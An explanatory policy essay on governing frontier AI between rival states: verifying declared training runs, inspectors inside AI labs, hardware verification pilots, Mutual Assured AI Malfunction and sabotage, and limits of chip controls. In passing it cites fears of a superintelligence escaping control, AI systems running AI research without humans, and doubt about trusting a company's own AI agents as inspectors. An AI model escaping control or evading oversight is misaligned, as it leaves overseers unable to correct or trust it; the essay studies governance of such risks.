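Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors can count them exactly, while measurements of nuclear powders and liquids contain errors. The chip supply chain is also more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

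These advantages will probably shrink, because better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of any given ability. Sastry and colleagues expect that some risky abilities will eventually be achievable on ordinary computers that no register covers. They advise governments to use the time gained from chip controls to build defences.

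## Could rival states verify limits on AI?

A government has to let inspectors in before they can count its chips, and it will want to know what else they might learn. Defenders of nuclear-trained experts say arms control taught those experts to design commitments a rival can check. No AI agreement between governments included verification by the end of 2026, so the evidence comes mostly from nuclear history and a few engineering pilots.

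### A duty to declare large training runs

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley works through a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and nobody in either country could carry out such a run undeclared or without monitors following it. Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, and he draws on arms control scholarship rather than a career in the field.

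The agreement would give each government only a warning of what the other was about to do, without limiting how capable either side's models became. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful. It also partly avoids the National Institute for Public Policy's published objection to "count-and-cap" arms control, because it would still involve counting but would set no cap.

The system would have five parts:

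1. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering.
2. A technical secretariat, governed jointly by the two countries, would receive a narrow set of these records or reports on chip use.
3. The secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring.
4. If the evidence suggested a breach, it would ask for "managed access", an arms control term for a visit in which the host may shield things the inspectors do not need to see.
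5. The two governments would have agreed beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens next.

Two governments would sign the agreement, but companies would carry out much of it under domestic law. To comply, each government would have to make its own developers keep honest records. The agreement would therefore fail without the domestic regulation that treaties supposedly displace.

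Daley assumes that both governments want this kind of warning. He thinks they might if they expect AI development to continue, do not believe a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and fear the cost of an emergency effort to catch up. But if a large enough lead would be decisive, the leader has good reason to refuse, and verification cannot give the two governments a common interest they lack. Daley does not try to show that his assumption holds.

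### What inspectors might learn

Arms races are expensive for everyone involved, yet countries seldom agree to limit them. Daley's first warning draws on a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that explains why. Each state needs to see enough of its rival's activity to judge whether the rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war.

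According to the theory, each government needs a certain amount of access to detect cheating by the other, but will grant only so much before it feels exposed. The two can agree only if neither needs more access than the other will allow. Often one does, especially when satellites and other distant sensors are not enough and inspectors must enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on together.

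Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missiles in silos with biological weapons to show how much verification depends on the technology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has few other uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley attributes this partly to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, which the technology made harder to settle.

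He places AI somewhere between missile silos and fermenters. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs a lot of power and cooling, so it is hard to hide. But the same cluster may serve scientific research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below the threshold might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks were, and which sites did national-security work.

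*If you can't trust, then verify* uses the American inspectors at the Russian missile factory as a precedent for allowing some kinds of computing and restricting others. The precedent is an encouraging sign that rival states might let inspectors in, but those inspectors could ignore any container too small to hold a banned missile. A forbidden training run has no minimum physical size, so inspectors would have to examine what the chips were doing, which is what the owner most wants to hide.

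Better technology may not solve this. Daley also warns that the analysis used to catch a forbidden run can extract secrets from records that looked harmless. A series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a pattern of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computers are. Analysts could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. They could also store the data until a future AI system could extract more from it.

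Better analysis reduces the access a monitoring government needs. It also reduces the access the other government will grant, because each record reveals more. An agreement becomes easier only if the access needed falls faster than the access granted. Daley's main claim is that progress on one verification problem can worsen another in this way. He supports it with reasoning and history rather than measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown, and it could well be small for a narrow agreement.

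Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls "filterability". Engineers would separate the information about whether a country is complying from everything else, and the inspected country could confirm what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley says this does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile government, and no rule for inspectors can limit what spy agencies infer from other sources.

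### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban required some on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

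A made-up example shows how much the four extra inspections might have helped. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven a 14% chance. If ten were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven.

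Seven inspections are clearly better in this example. Whether 81% is good enough is a matter of judgment, which depends on how much harm a few secret tests would do and how much each government fears that visiting inspectors will spy.

Daley's third warning is that political opponents of an agreement can exploit this kind of uncertainty. The warning comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, which covers a dispute about nuclear tests in large underground cavities. A cavity weakens the seismic signal, so a state could in theory hide a test. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be to cheat this way, given the geology, the construction work and the other evidence a test might leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters emphasised its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

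A compute threshold would cause similar arguments. Negotiators would have to decide how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. They would also have to decide when better algorithms had made the threshold obsolete. Even a perfect count of training compute would miss some progress, because models that reason at length can gain abilities from extra computing power during use. Some critics would find real defects in the agreement, and others would demand a standard no system could meet.

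Daley argues that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

Ankit Panda and James McKeon give related advice from the nuclear field, warning in their essay against designing verification around the worst case. They recognise why governments do this, since the fear of a Soviet first strike never fully left American planning. They think the dominant fears in AI are a superintelligence that escapes control and an adversary that crosses a key threshold first.

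The advice is easier to follow for some agreements than for others. Under Daley's agreement, a missed training run would take the other side by surprise. One missed run could defeat the purpose of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which is meant to prevent human extinction. People who want a strict ban can reasonably ask for a very high chance of detection, but that would require the most intrusive inspections, which a rival would be least likely to accept.

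### Preparing before negotiations begin

Panda and McKeon also urge people in AI to start technical work before an agreement looks politically possible. They recommend gathering technical advisers early and setting up an exchange between verification experts. They describe definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)". For Daley's agreement, for example, negotiators would have to decide whether later training of the same model counts toward its total, who must declare a run that several companies share, and which chips the agreement covers once manufacturers release new ones.

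One of their precedents is the pair of Joint Verification Experiments in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American underground explosion in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in what is now Kazakhstan. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting such tests to 150 kilotons, but had argued for years about how to measure an explosion's size. The treaty came into force in 1990, after they agreed on better methods. In a modest AI version, engineers from both countries might train a small, harmless model on each other's territory and compare the monitors' readings with the known amount of computation.

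Scientists can also begin without much support from political leaders. Daley cites an international group of experts who spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the global monitoring system for nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for a programme that long, so he wants short rounds of joint testing that might start as unofficial exercises. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on which threats to test against, and independent teams to repeat the work. This would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close.

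Preparation will achieve little if governments do not want an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) offers two tests for arms control, based on attempts from ancient times to the present. The paper covers military uses of AI, and Paul Scharre's background is in the US Army and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. The first test is desirability. States weigh a weapon's military value against the suffering or disruption it causes, and they usually care most about its value. The second is feasibility, which depends on how clear the limit is, whether states can keep to it, whether they can check on each other, and how many countries have to take part.

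States would have little desire for a ban on more capable AI because the technology has such large military and commercial value. Daley's proposed duty to declare training runs would be more appealing, since neither side would give up a capability. The duty would also apply above a fairly clear limit, set as a number of computing operations, and few countries would need to join at first. Verification is the weakest part of the proposal, though Scharre and Lamberth note that states sometimes manage without formal inspections by relying on their own intelligence agencies. They also find that few agreements have had no violations, but that partly successful ones can still reduce harm.

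### What happens after a violation

Even a good inspectorate needs someone to act on its findings. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how international agencies responded when members broke the rules. The IAEA can inspect, judge the evidence and report to the UN Security Council, but it has no power to punish a country, so any punishment depends on governments.

In Iran's case this worked for a while. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, the IAEA investigated, found that Iran had broken its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, then negotiations. The agreement they produced took effect in 2016 and gave Iran sanctions relief in return for limits on its programme and extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and the agreement became much weaker. American officials had complained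 that the inspections were inadequate, which the agreement's supporters denied.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has stronger formal inspection powers. It can order a "challenge inspection" of any member at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights for violating the chemical weapons ban, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the organisation had opened no official investigation by the time Wasil wrote.

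These cases are discouraging for AI because China and the United States both have vetoes in the Security Council, so either could block action on an agency's report against it. The two governments would have to enforce an agreement themselves, as Washington and Moscow did with theirs. Daley suggests increasingly severe steps, such as extra inspections and then a suspension of access to each other's markets. Wasil still thinks inspectors are valuable, since governments need facts that both sides trust, but he expects compliance to rise and fall with politics.

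Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked on Baker's 2025 verification design, reached a similar view during the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage (2025) observed that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks the computing supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one, but he argues that such an agency cannot decide what to do about a country that rejects the rules.

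He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see Iran's uranium enrichment, but the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. With AI, tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but tracking the largest thousand would be much harder. It could be harder still to discover that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its automated research.

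Limits on AI are also harder to verify because states may have little time to respond to a violation. The agreement with Iran kept the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous AI activities might be hours or less, though it might also be months. Daley wants monitoring during training runs, because a warning that comes after someone has copied the finished model is too late to be of much use.

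The nuclear record got worse after Brundage wrote. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up its programme had not succeeded. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement. The centre doubts that anyone can rebuild the old treaty system now that there are three major nuclear powers. It is more hopeful about agreements on AI in the nuclear domain, where it thinks there may be more room for cooperation than elsewhere.

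### Inspectors inside AI companies

Some AI researchers think the technical difficulties are a distraction. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the United States and China could verify a slowdown through what they call whole-lab inspection, using human inspectors and no new hardware. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, and they credit its founder, Dan Hendrycks, with suggesting the idea.

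Inspectors from both countries would work inside the leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but could not change anything. Choussat and Khoja say this would be fairly easy to set up because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI agents, including the company's own, to search this material for possible violations.

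This much access would let the two governments enforce rules they could not enforce by counting chips alone. For example, they could forbid AI systems to conduct AI research on their own, and inspectors would check the purpose of the jobs using the most computing power. They could also restrict post-training, in which developers refine a model after its main training, so that general abilities stayed roughly where they were while safety training and some medical work continued. To find hidden projects, the governments would combine chip makers' records with satellite images and data on electricity use.

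The proposal avoids one set of problems by accepting the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors from a rival country would see almost everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal most of these secrets, since employees change jobs often and companies are vulnerable to bribery and hacking. But stealing takes effort, and a spy gets only part of what an invited inspector could read. They may be right that secrecy is weak now, but a government could respond by improving security instead of admitting inspectors.

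Choussat and Khoja also compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. But those warheads were under covers, and the inspectors did not study their designs. Reading a company's code would be closer to reading the blueprints. Using a company's own AI agents to search for violations is another weakness, since the agreement would exist partly because people did not trust such systems.

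A reader commenting on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that inspectors would not have access to classified sites and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in an important technology. The reply was that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and that refusing to admit inspectors would itself justify coercion or sabotage, as with nuclear enrichment sites. Iran is the obvious test of that reply, and bombing has not settled the dispute there. China has nuclear weapons, so treating it the same way would be far more dangerous.

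The idea is more convincing inside one country, where a government can order companies to admit auditors and there is less fear of foreign spies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something like this, with private auditors who would have deep but secure access to non-public information and would check companies' claims about safety and security. Such auditors could later help with an international agreement, because they would already know which records mattered and how a laboratory could hide something. A rival government might accept some of their findings without sending its own people.

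### What exists so far

The table compares what a US–China agreement would need with what engineers and governments had produced by late 2026.

| What an agreement would need | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tests on private data that reveal only the agreed answer | OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Lawfare |
| A way to confirm that computers did the declared work | Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips |
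| Devices that resist a determined attacker | Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat them |
| A joint secretariat with rights of access | Proposed only |
| Inspectors from a rival country inside AI companies | Proposed only |
| Agreed consequences for cheating | Proposed only |
| A channel for urgent warnings | The two governments have agreed to set one up |

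Amodo's pilot relies on recomputation. A device copies the traffic between machines, and a trusted computer repeats some of the declared work and checks whether the results match. If the method proves reliable, it could support claims such as "these chips only run finished models" or "this model is the one that passed the safety tests". Amodo wants to keep these claims narrow so that the model, the customers' data and the rest of the data centre stay private. At Lucid, the attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures, which makes the exercise more credible than a company's own demonstration.

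But Amodo's article, which describes both projects, reports no results from either. The pilots also use few chips, whereas a large training cluster has thousands. OpenMined's partners had no reason to sabotage the demonstration, while a system for the United States and China would have to withstand sabotage by a government with large resources and control of the building. The pilots are evidence that parts of the task are possible, but much weaker evidence that a complete system would withstand an adversary.

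Estimates of which verification methods are ready vary with how much proof the writer expects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power and whether a developer followed its own safety procedures. Baker and his colleagues are more cautious about their later design, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which still needs major research. A September 2026 essay, *The Scramble*, argues that negotiators in a crisis will have to use spies, satellites, inspectors and export records because better tools will not be ready. It calls for more work on quickly deployable methods and more experience of arms control and deal-making.

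Most of the people building verification tools come from computing. Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper in which researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks called for expertise in computer security, hardware and cryptography. It also names two nuclear programmes as inspirations, the Joint Verification Experiments and Project Vela, an American effort to detect nuclear tests. Nuclear institutions have had some direct part too, as contributors to the report by Harack and colleagues include people from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which has long worked on arms control. Their influence is easier to see in the advice about access, definitions and politics than in the verification technology.

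Political progress has been slower than the engineering. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Good verification would partly answer that objection by letting Washington check whether China had paused, but it would not help if Beijing preferred to continue.

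Later that month the two governments agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel at a summit that produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They scheduled the first talks for November. Bessent said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would be used to report incidents after they happened, whereas Daley's agreement would give notice before a large training run. The Institute for Progress has recommended that Washington also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

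Before the September talks, Chinese state television argued in a commentary that the United States should investigate its own AI companies and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models. Many observers read the commentary as a statement of Beijing's terms. The Center for American Progress points out that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Such audits would give American negotiators something to show Beijing and could begin without a treaty.

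## How did deterrence enter AI strategy?

A government deters another by threatening to punish an action so severely, or make it so likely to fail, that the other decides against it. This does not require the other government's consent, whereas inspectors can check a limit on AI only if that government lets them in. The best-known application of deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which an AI researcher and two technology executives proposed in March 2025. Scholars of deterrence and war wrote several of the most detailed critiques of it.

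### What nuclear deterrence needs

The United States and the Soviet Union could deter each other because four conditions held reasonably well. A nuclear attack was unmistakable, even if warning systems sometimes gave false alarms. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive, on submarines for example, for it to strike back. Both governments knew roughly how much damage retaliation would do to them. Finally, the threat to retaliate was credible, although carrying it out might have been suicidal, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophic loss seriously. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives this explanation in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers that RAND and Perry World House commissioned.

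Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. Deterrence by denial instead convinces a rival that the action would fail. A standard example is giving an ally better weapons to resist an invasion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this distinction in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an early critique of the AI proposal. Denial tends to be less dangerous than punishment, but it may not deter anyone unless failure is almost certain.

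### From retaliation to sabotage

Writers on AI had used ideas from deterrence before 2025. Hatz cites a 2022 chapter by Seth Baum and three co-authors, who suggested that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called in *Time* for an international halt to frontier AI development. To enforce the treaty, he wanted the countries that signed it to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

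In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed threats that could deter AI projects before any treaty existed. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might dominate all the others or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten rival states' survival, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack. If every government expects this, none should bid for dominance.

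Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. Under nonproliferation, governments would keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by controlling chips and securing models' trained parameters. Under competitiveness, the United States would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces. But in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM the linchpin of the strategy, because it is supposed to restrain the most dangerous projects.

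At first it was unclear whether MAIM was meant as a prediction or a recommendation. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised this problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and tested MAIM only as a prediction. Hendrycks and Khoja later answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that it is both. They predict that states will want to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whatever anyone recommends. They also recommend making that impulse safer through agreed steps of escalation, talks about which activities would provoke a response, and ways for each side to see what the other is doing.

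*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as a bid for dominance. The nuclear precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and so kept both superpowers vulnerable. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would keep the AI projects themselves vulnerable, whereas nuclear deterrence required each side's weapons to be able to survive an attack.

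### Can rivals see the project and agree on the line?

A rival could easily find a large data centre but would also need to know what its owner was doing with it. Hendrycks and his co-authors single out one activity as worth deterring, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be detectable from outside.

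MIRI objects that a recursion is about the last point at which anyone could react. If it went faster than expected, a government would have almost no time to notice, decide and act. There may also be no clear moment when it begins. AI systems take over research one task at a time, so a developer could move toward full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. A foreign government would have to judge this progress through spies, when even developers find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. Developers can also add abilities after a model's main training.

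Jason Ross Arnold's main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the problem of observation. Mazarr thinks poor information would make MAIM dangerous as well as ineffective. If neither side knew when the critical moment had come, each would be almost paranoid about the other, and a mistake could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also point out that security at AI companies is lax, so a capable intelligence service can learn a good deal. Finally, they deny that deterrence requires a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would count, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

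Mueller's paper partly supports the last reply. A precise line can encourage a rival to go right up to it, and leaders dislike commitments that leave them no choice. But the comparison with the power grid doesn't solve the harder problem of detection, because progress in a laboratory isn't as visible as a blackout. Hendrycks and Khoja want transparency measures to help with this, and they expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs good information before it can make the threat convincing.

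Events in 2026 provide a rough test. The employees who signed the July letter on pacing described almost exactly the line Hendrycks had drawn. Washington and Beijing have since publicly agreed only on their dialogue and incident channel. Covert sabotage might not have become public, and the governments may not have believed the employees. Still, if both governments recognised recursion as a line, they would probably have issued at least some open warnings about crossing it.

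### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

To work by denial, sabotage has to stop a project or come close. MIRI doubts that it can, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model and their hardware is spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both continued at a slower pace. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

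A simple calculation shows why merely slowing a project may not deter. Let *G* be the value a government places on winning, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* the extra loss from sabotage compared with stopping voluntarily. If the government cares only about average results, the threat deters it when:

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

If a government values winning at nine times the extra loss from being sabotaged rather than stopping voluntarily, sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in a March 2025 RAND commentary that this extra loss might be very small, since a government that stops voluntarily loses its project too. Even a slight chance of winning would then make continuing worthwhile.

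The threatening government could raise *C* by promising to attack targets other than AI. If the extra loss were as large as the prize, sabotage would need to work only half the time to deter. But this would be punishment rather than denial, and MIRI considers it far more likely to escalate. Some governments would also be more cautious than the formula assumes. A leader who dreads losing a huge investment might stop at a much lower risk of sabotage.

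Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection and may choose less risky research methods. If it pushes ahead anyway, its rivals learn how determined it is. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which treats deterrence as promising, similarly expects it to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

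Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. They say critics should therefore not judge it by whether a victim could identify the attacker or strike back. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent offers equally weak support for sabotage and for forcing inspectors on a country, because the dispute with Iran continues and China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

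### How strategists would prevent the attacks

Mueller's paper in the RAND and Perry World House collection reverses MAIM by treating preventive attacks on AI projects as the danger. He considers how the United States and China might deter each other from launching them. A government could protect its AI industry so that attacks fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive by reassuring its rival and sharing benefits. These methods can conflict. For example, a government cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival.

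He thinks limited attacks are the hardest to deter. A country could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might conceal a smaller operation, and few people would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for one. A small attack could still grow into a large war. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to carry out limited sabotage and keep it limited. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss the steps of escalation in advance, though a government under attack might not follow the plan.

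Mazarr complains that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. He argues that stability in the Cold War came from the futility of striking first, so AI rivals should make each other's first strikes futile too. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-related attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want a more resilient American AI industry and defences against rapidly changing military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

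Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side will face a sudden defeat. He also writes that it will probably require new approaches beyond today's language models. The employees' letter of July 2026 gives some reason to doubt that governments will have that much time. In an 80,000 Hours interview, one of two guests who had written together on AI and nuclear deterrence said that nuclear specialists do not necessarily keep up with the latest AI breakthroughs.

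James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why wars happen, questions the premise that the winner of the AI race could dominate everyone else. He argues in the same collection as Mueller that advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. Such an attack would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and disconnect them from networks. A country with nuclear weapons could therefore lose the AI race and still be very hard to conquer or coerce. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. Nobody can test either view, and Mueller warns that leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. A government that wrongly feared losing its deterrent might attack.

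### Mutual vulnerability and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Another RAND study, *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025), considers when rivals become willing to make agreements. Benjamin Boudreaux wrote it with three colleagues, including Edward Geist, the historian of nuclear civil defence. According to Hatz, they contrast the Baruch Plan, which Moscow rejected as one-sided, with the more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

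They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see the benefits of restraint. This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, who call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". In their view, wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them.

The order of events fits this explanation. The superpowers negotiated the NPT in the 1960s, after the Soviet Union had acquired missiles that could reach the United States. But a single case cannot show that vulnerability was necessary, and Washington and Moscow also both wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The early treaty was limited. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out, and that the treaty lacked effective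 verification.

By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other's society, and neither could do much to prevent it. Under MAIM, by contrast, a government would have to leave its AI projects open to attack even though it could still protect them. Mueller points out that leaving them exposed would be difficult in the United States, where several private companies own large and partly redundant systems. If Boudreaux and his colleagues are right about the NPT, an agreement on AI may have to wait for a stalemate, which governments cannot easily create on purpose.

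### Who brought deterrence into AI

None of the three people who proposed MAIM had a nuclear career, which counts against the claim that arms control veterans brought deterrence into AI strategy. Adam Khoja, who helped Hendrycks answer MAIM's critics, studied mathematics and computer science. Schmidt was associated with Henry Kissinger, but that doesn't show where the idea of sabotage came from. Hendrycks and Khoja say they use the comparison with nuclear deterrence mainly to explain MAIM and base their argument on features of AI.

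Specialists entered this debate mostly as critics. Mazarr wrote a book on North Korea's nuclear programme and later a RAND guide to deterrence. MIRI took many of its conditions for assessing MAIM from that guide. Tristan Volpe, who has studied how states use their ability to build nuclear weapons as leverage, and Jane Vaynman wrote the collection's paper on arms control. They think traditional arms control suits AI badly, and propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set standards to make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware. Mueller and Fearon are better described as general scholars of war, so the debate is not simply between nuclear experts and AI experts.

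Deterrence and treaties involve different bargains, though critics of nuclear-trained experts tend to list them together as habits of the same profession. Cold War strategists such as Thomas Schelling did work on both, and some treaties existed to make deterrence safer. But in a treaty, each government gives up something it could do in return for the other's restraint, and both agree on definitions, access and a way to settle disputes. Under deterrence, a government promises only that it will not carry out its threat if the other side holds back. It can make that offer without negotiating and rely on its own spies to judge whether the other side has held back.

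People can support either MAIM or a treaty while rejecting the other. David Abecassis, whom Hendrycks and Khoja name among MAIM's critics, helped write the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt dangerous AI development by agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja began with threats. They say that the simplest versions of MAIM need no new treaty, while the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Khoja's later proposal for whole-lab inspection depends on agreement. A threat of sabotage might push a government to accept the inspectors, but they could work only with its cooperation.

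## Can control of chips work when AI spreads?

Most proposals to control AI through inspection or sabotage target large collections of chips. Critics object that AI can spread in ways that don't depend on such collections. If so, the United States and China could account for every chip in their data centres while companies and individuals elsewhere gained the abilities that worried the two governments.

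Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made this objection in a June 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers. Horowitz is a political scientist who had earlier written a book on how new forms of military power spread between countries. They describe the nuclear nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which lets some countries have nuclear materials for energy and denies them to countries that want weapons. Such a cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get any other way.

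They argue that AI does not fit because it has many uses, it lacks an excludable input (one that suppliers can withhold, such as plutonium), and its strategic value rises by degrees.

### A technology with many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and arguments about it are usually tied to arguments about weapons. Most uses of AI, by contrast, are commercial, and even armed forces want it mainly for tasks such as decision support. Horowitz and Kahn are right that broad restrictions on AI therefore have a serious drawback. A government that holds back AI models to avoid their dangers also gives up their benefits.

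Governments can still control a general-purpose technology by restricting one activity, such as training runs above a certain size, while leaving people free to use existing models, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next models are, and the evidence on that has changed since 2025. Horowitz and Kahn thought it uncertain whether AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. They pointed out that a larger supply of physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to acquire, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. Their doubt is still reasonable for some weapons, but it is harder to apply to hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws.

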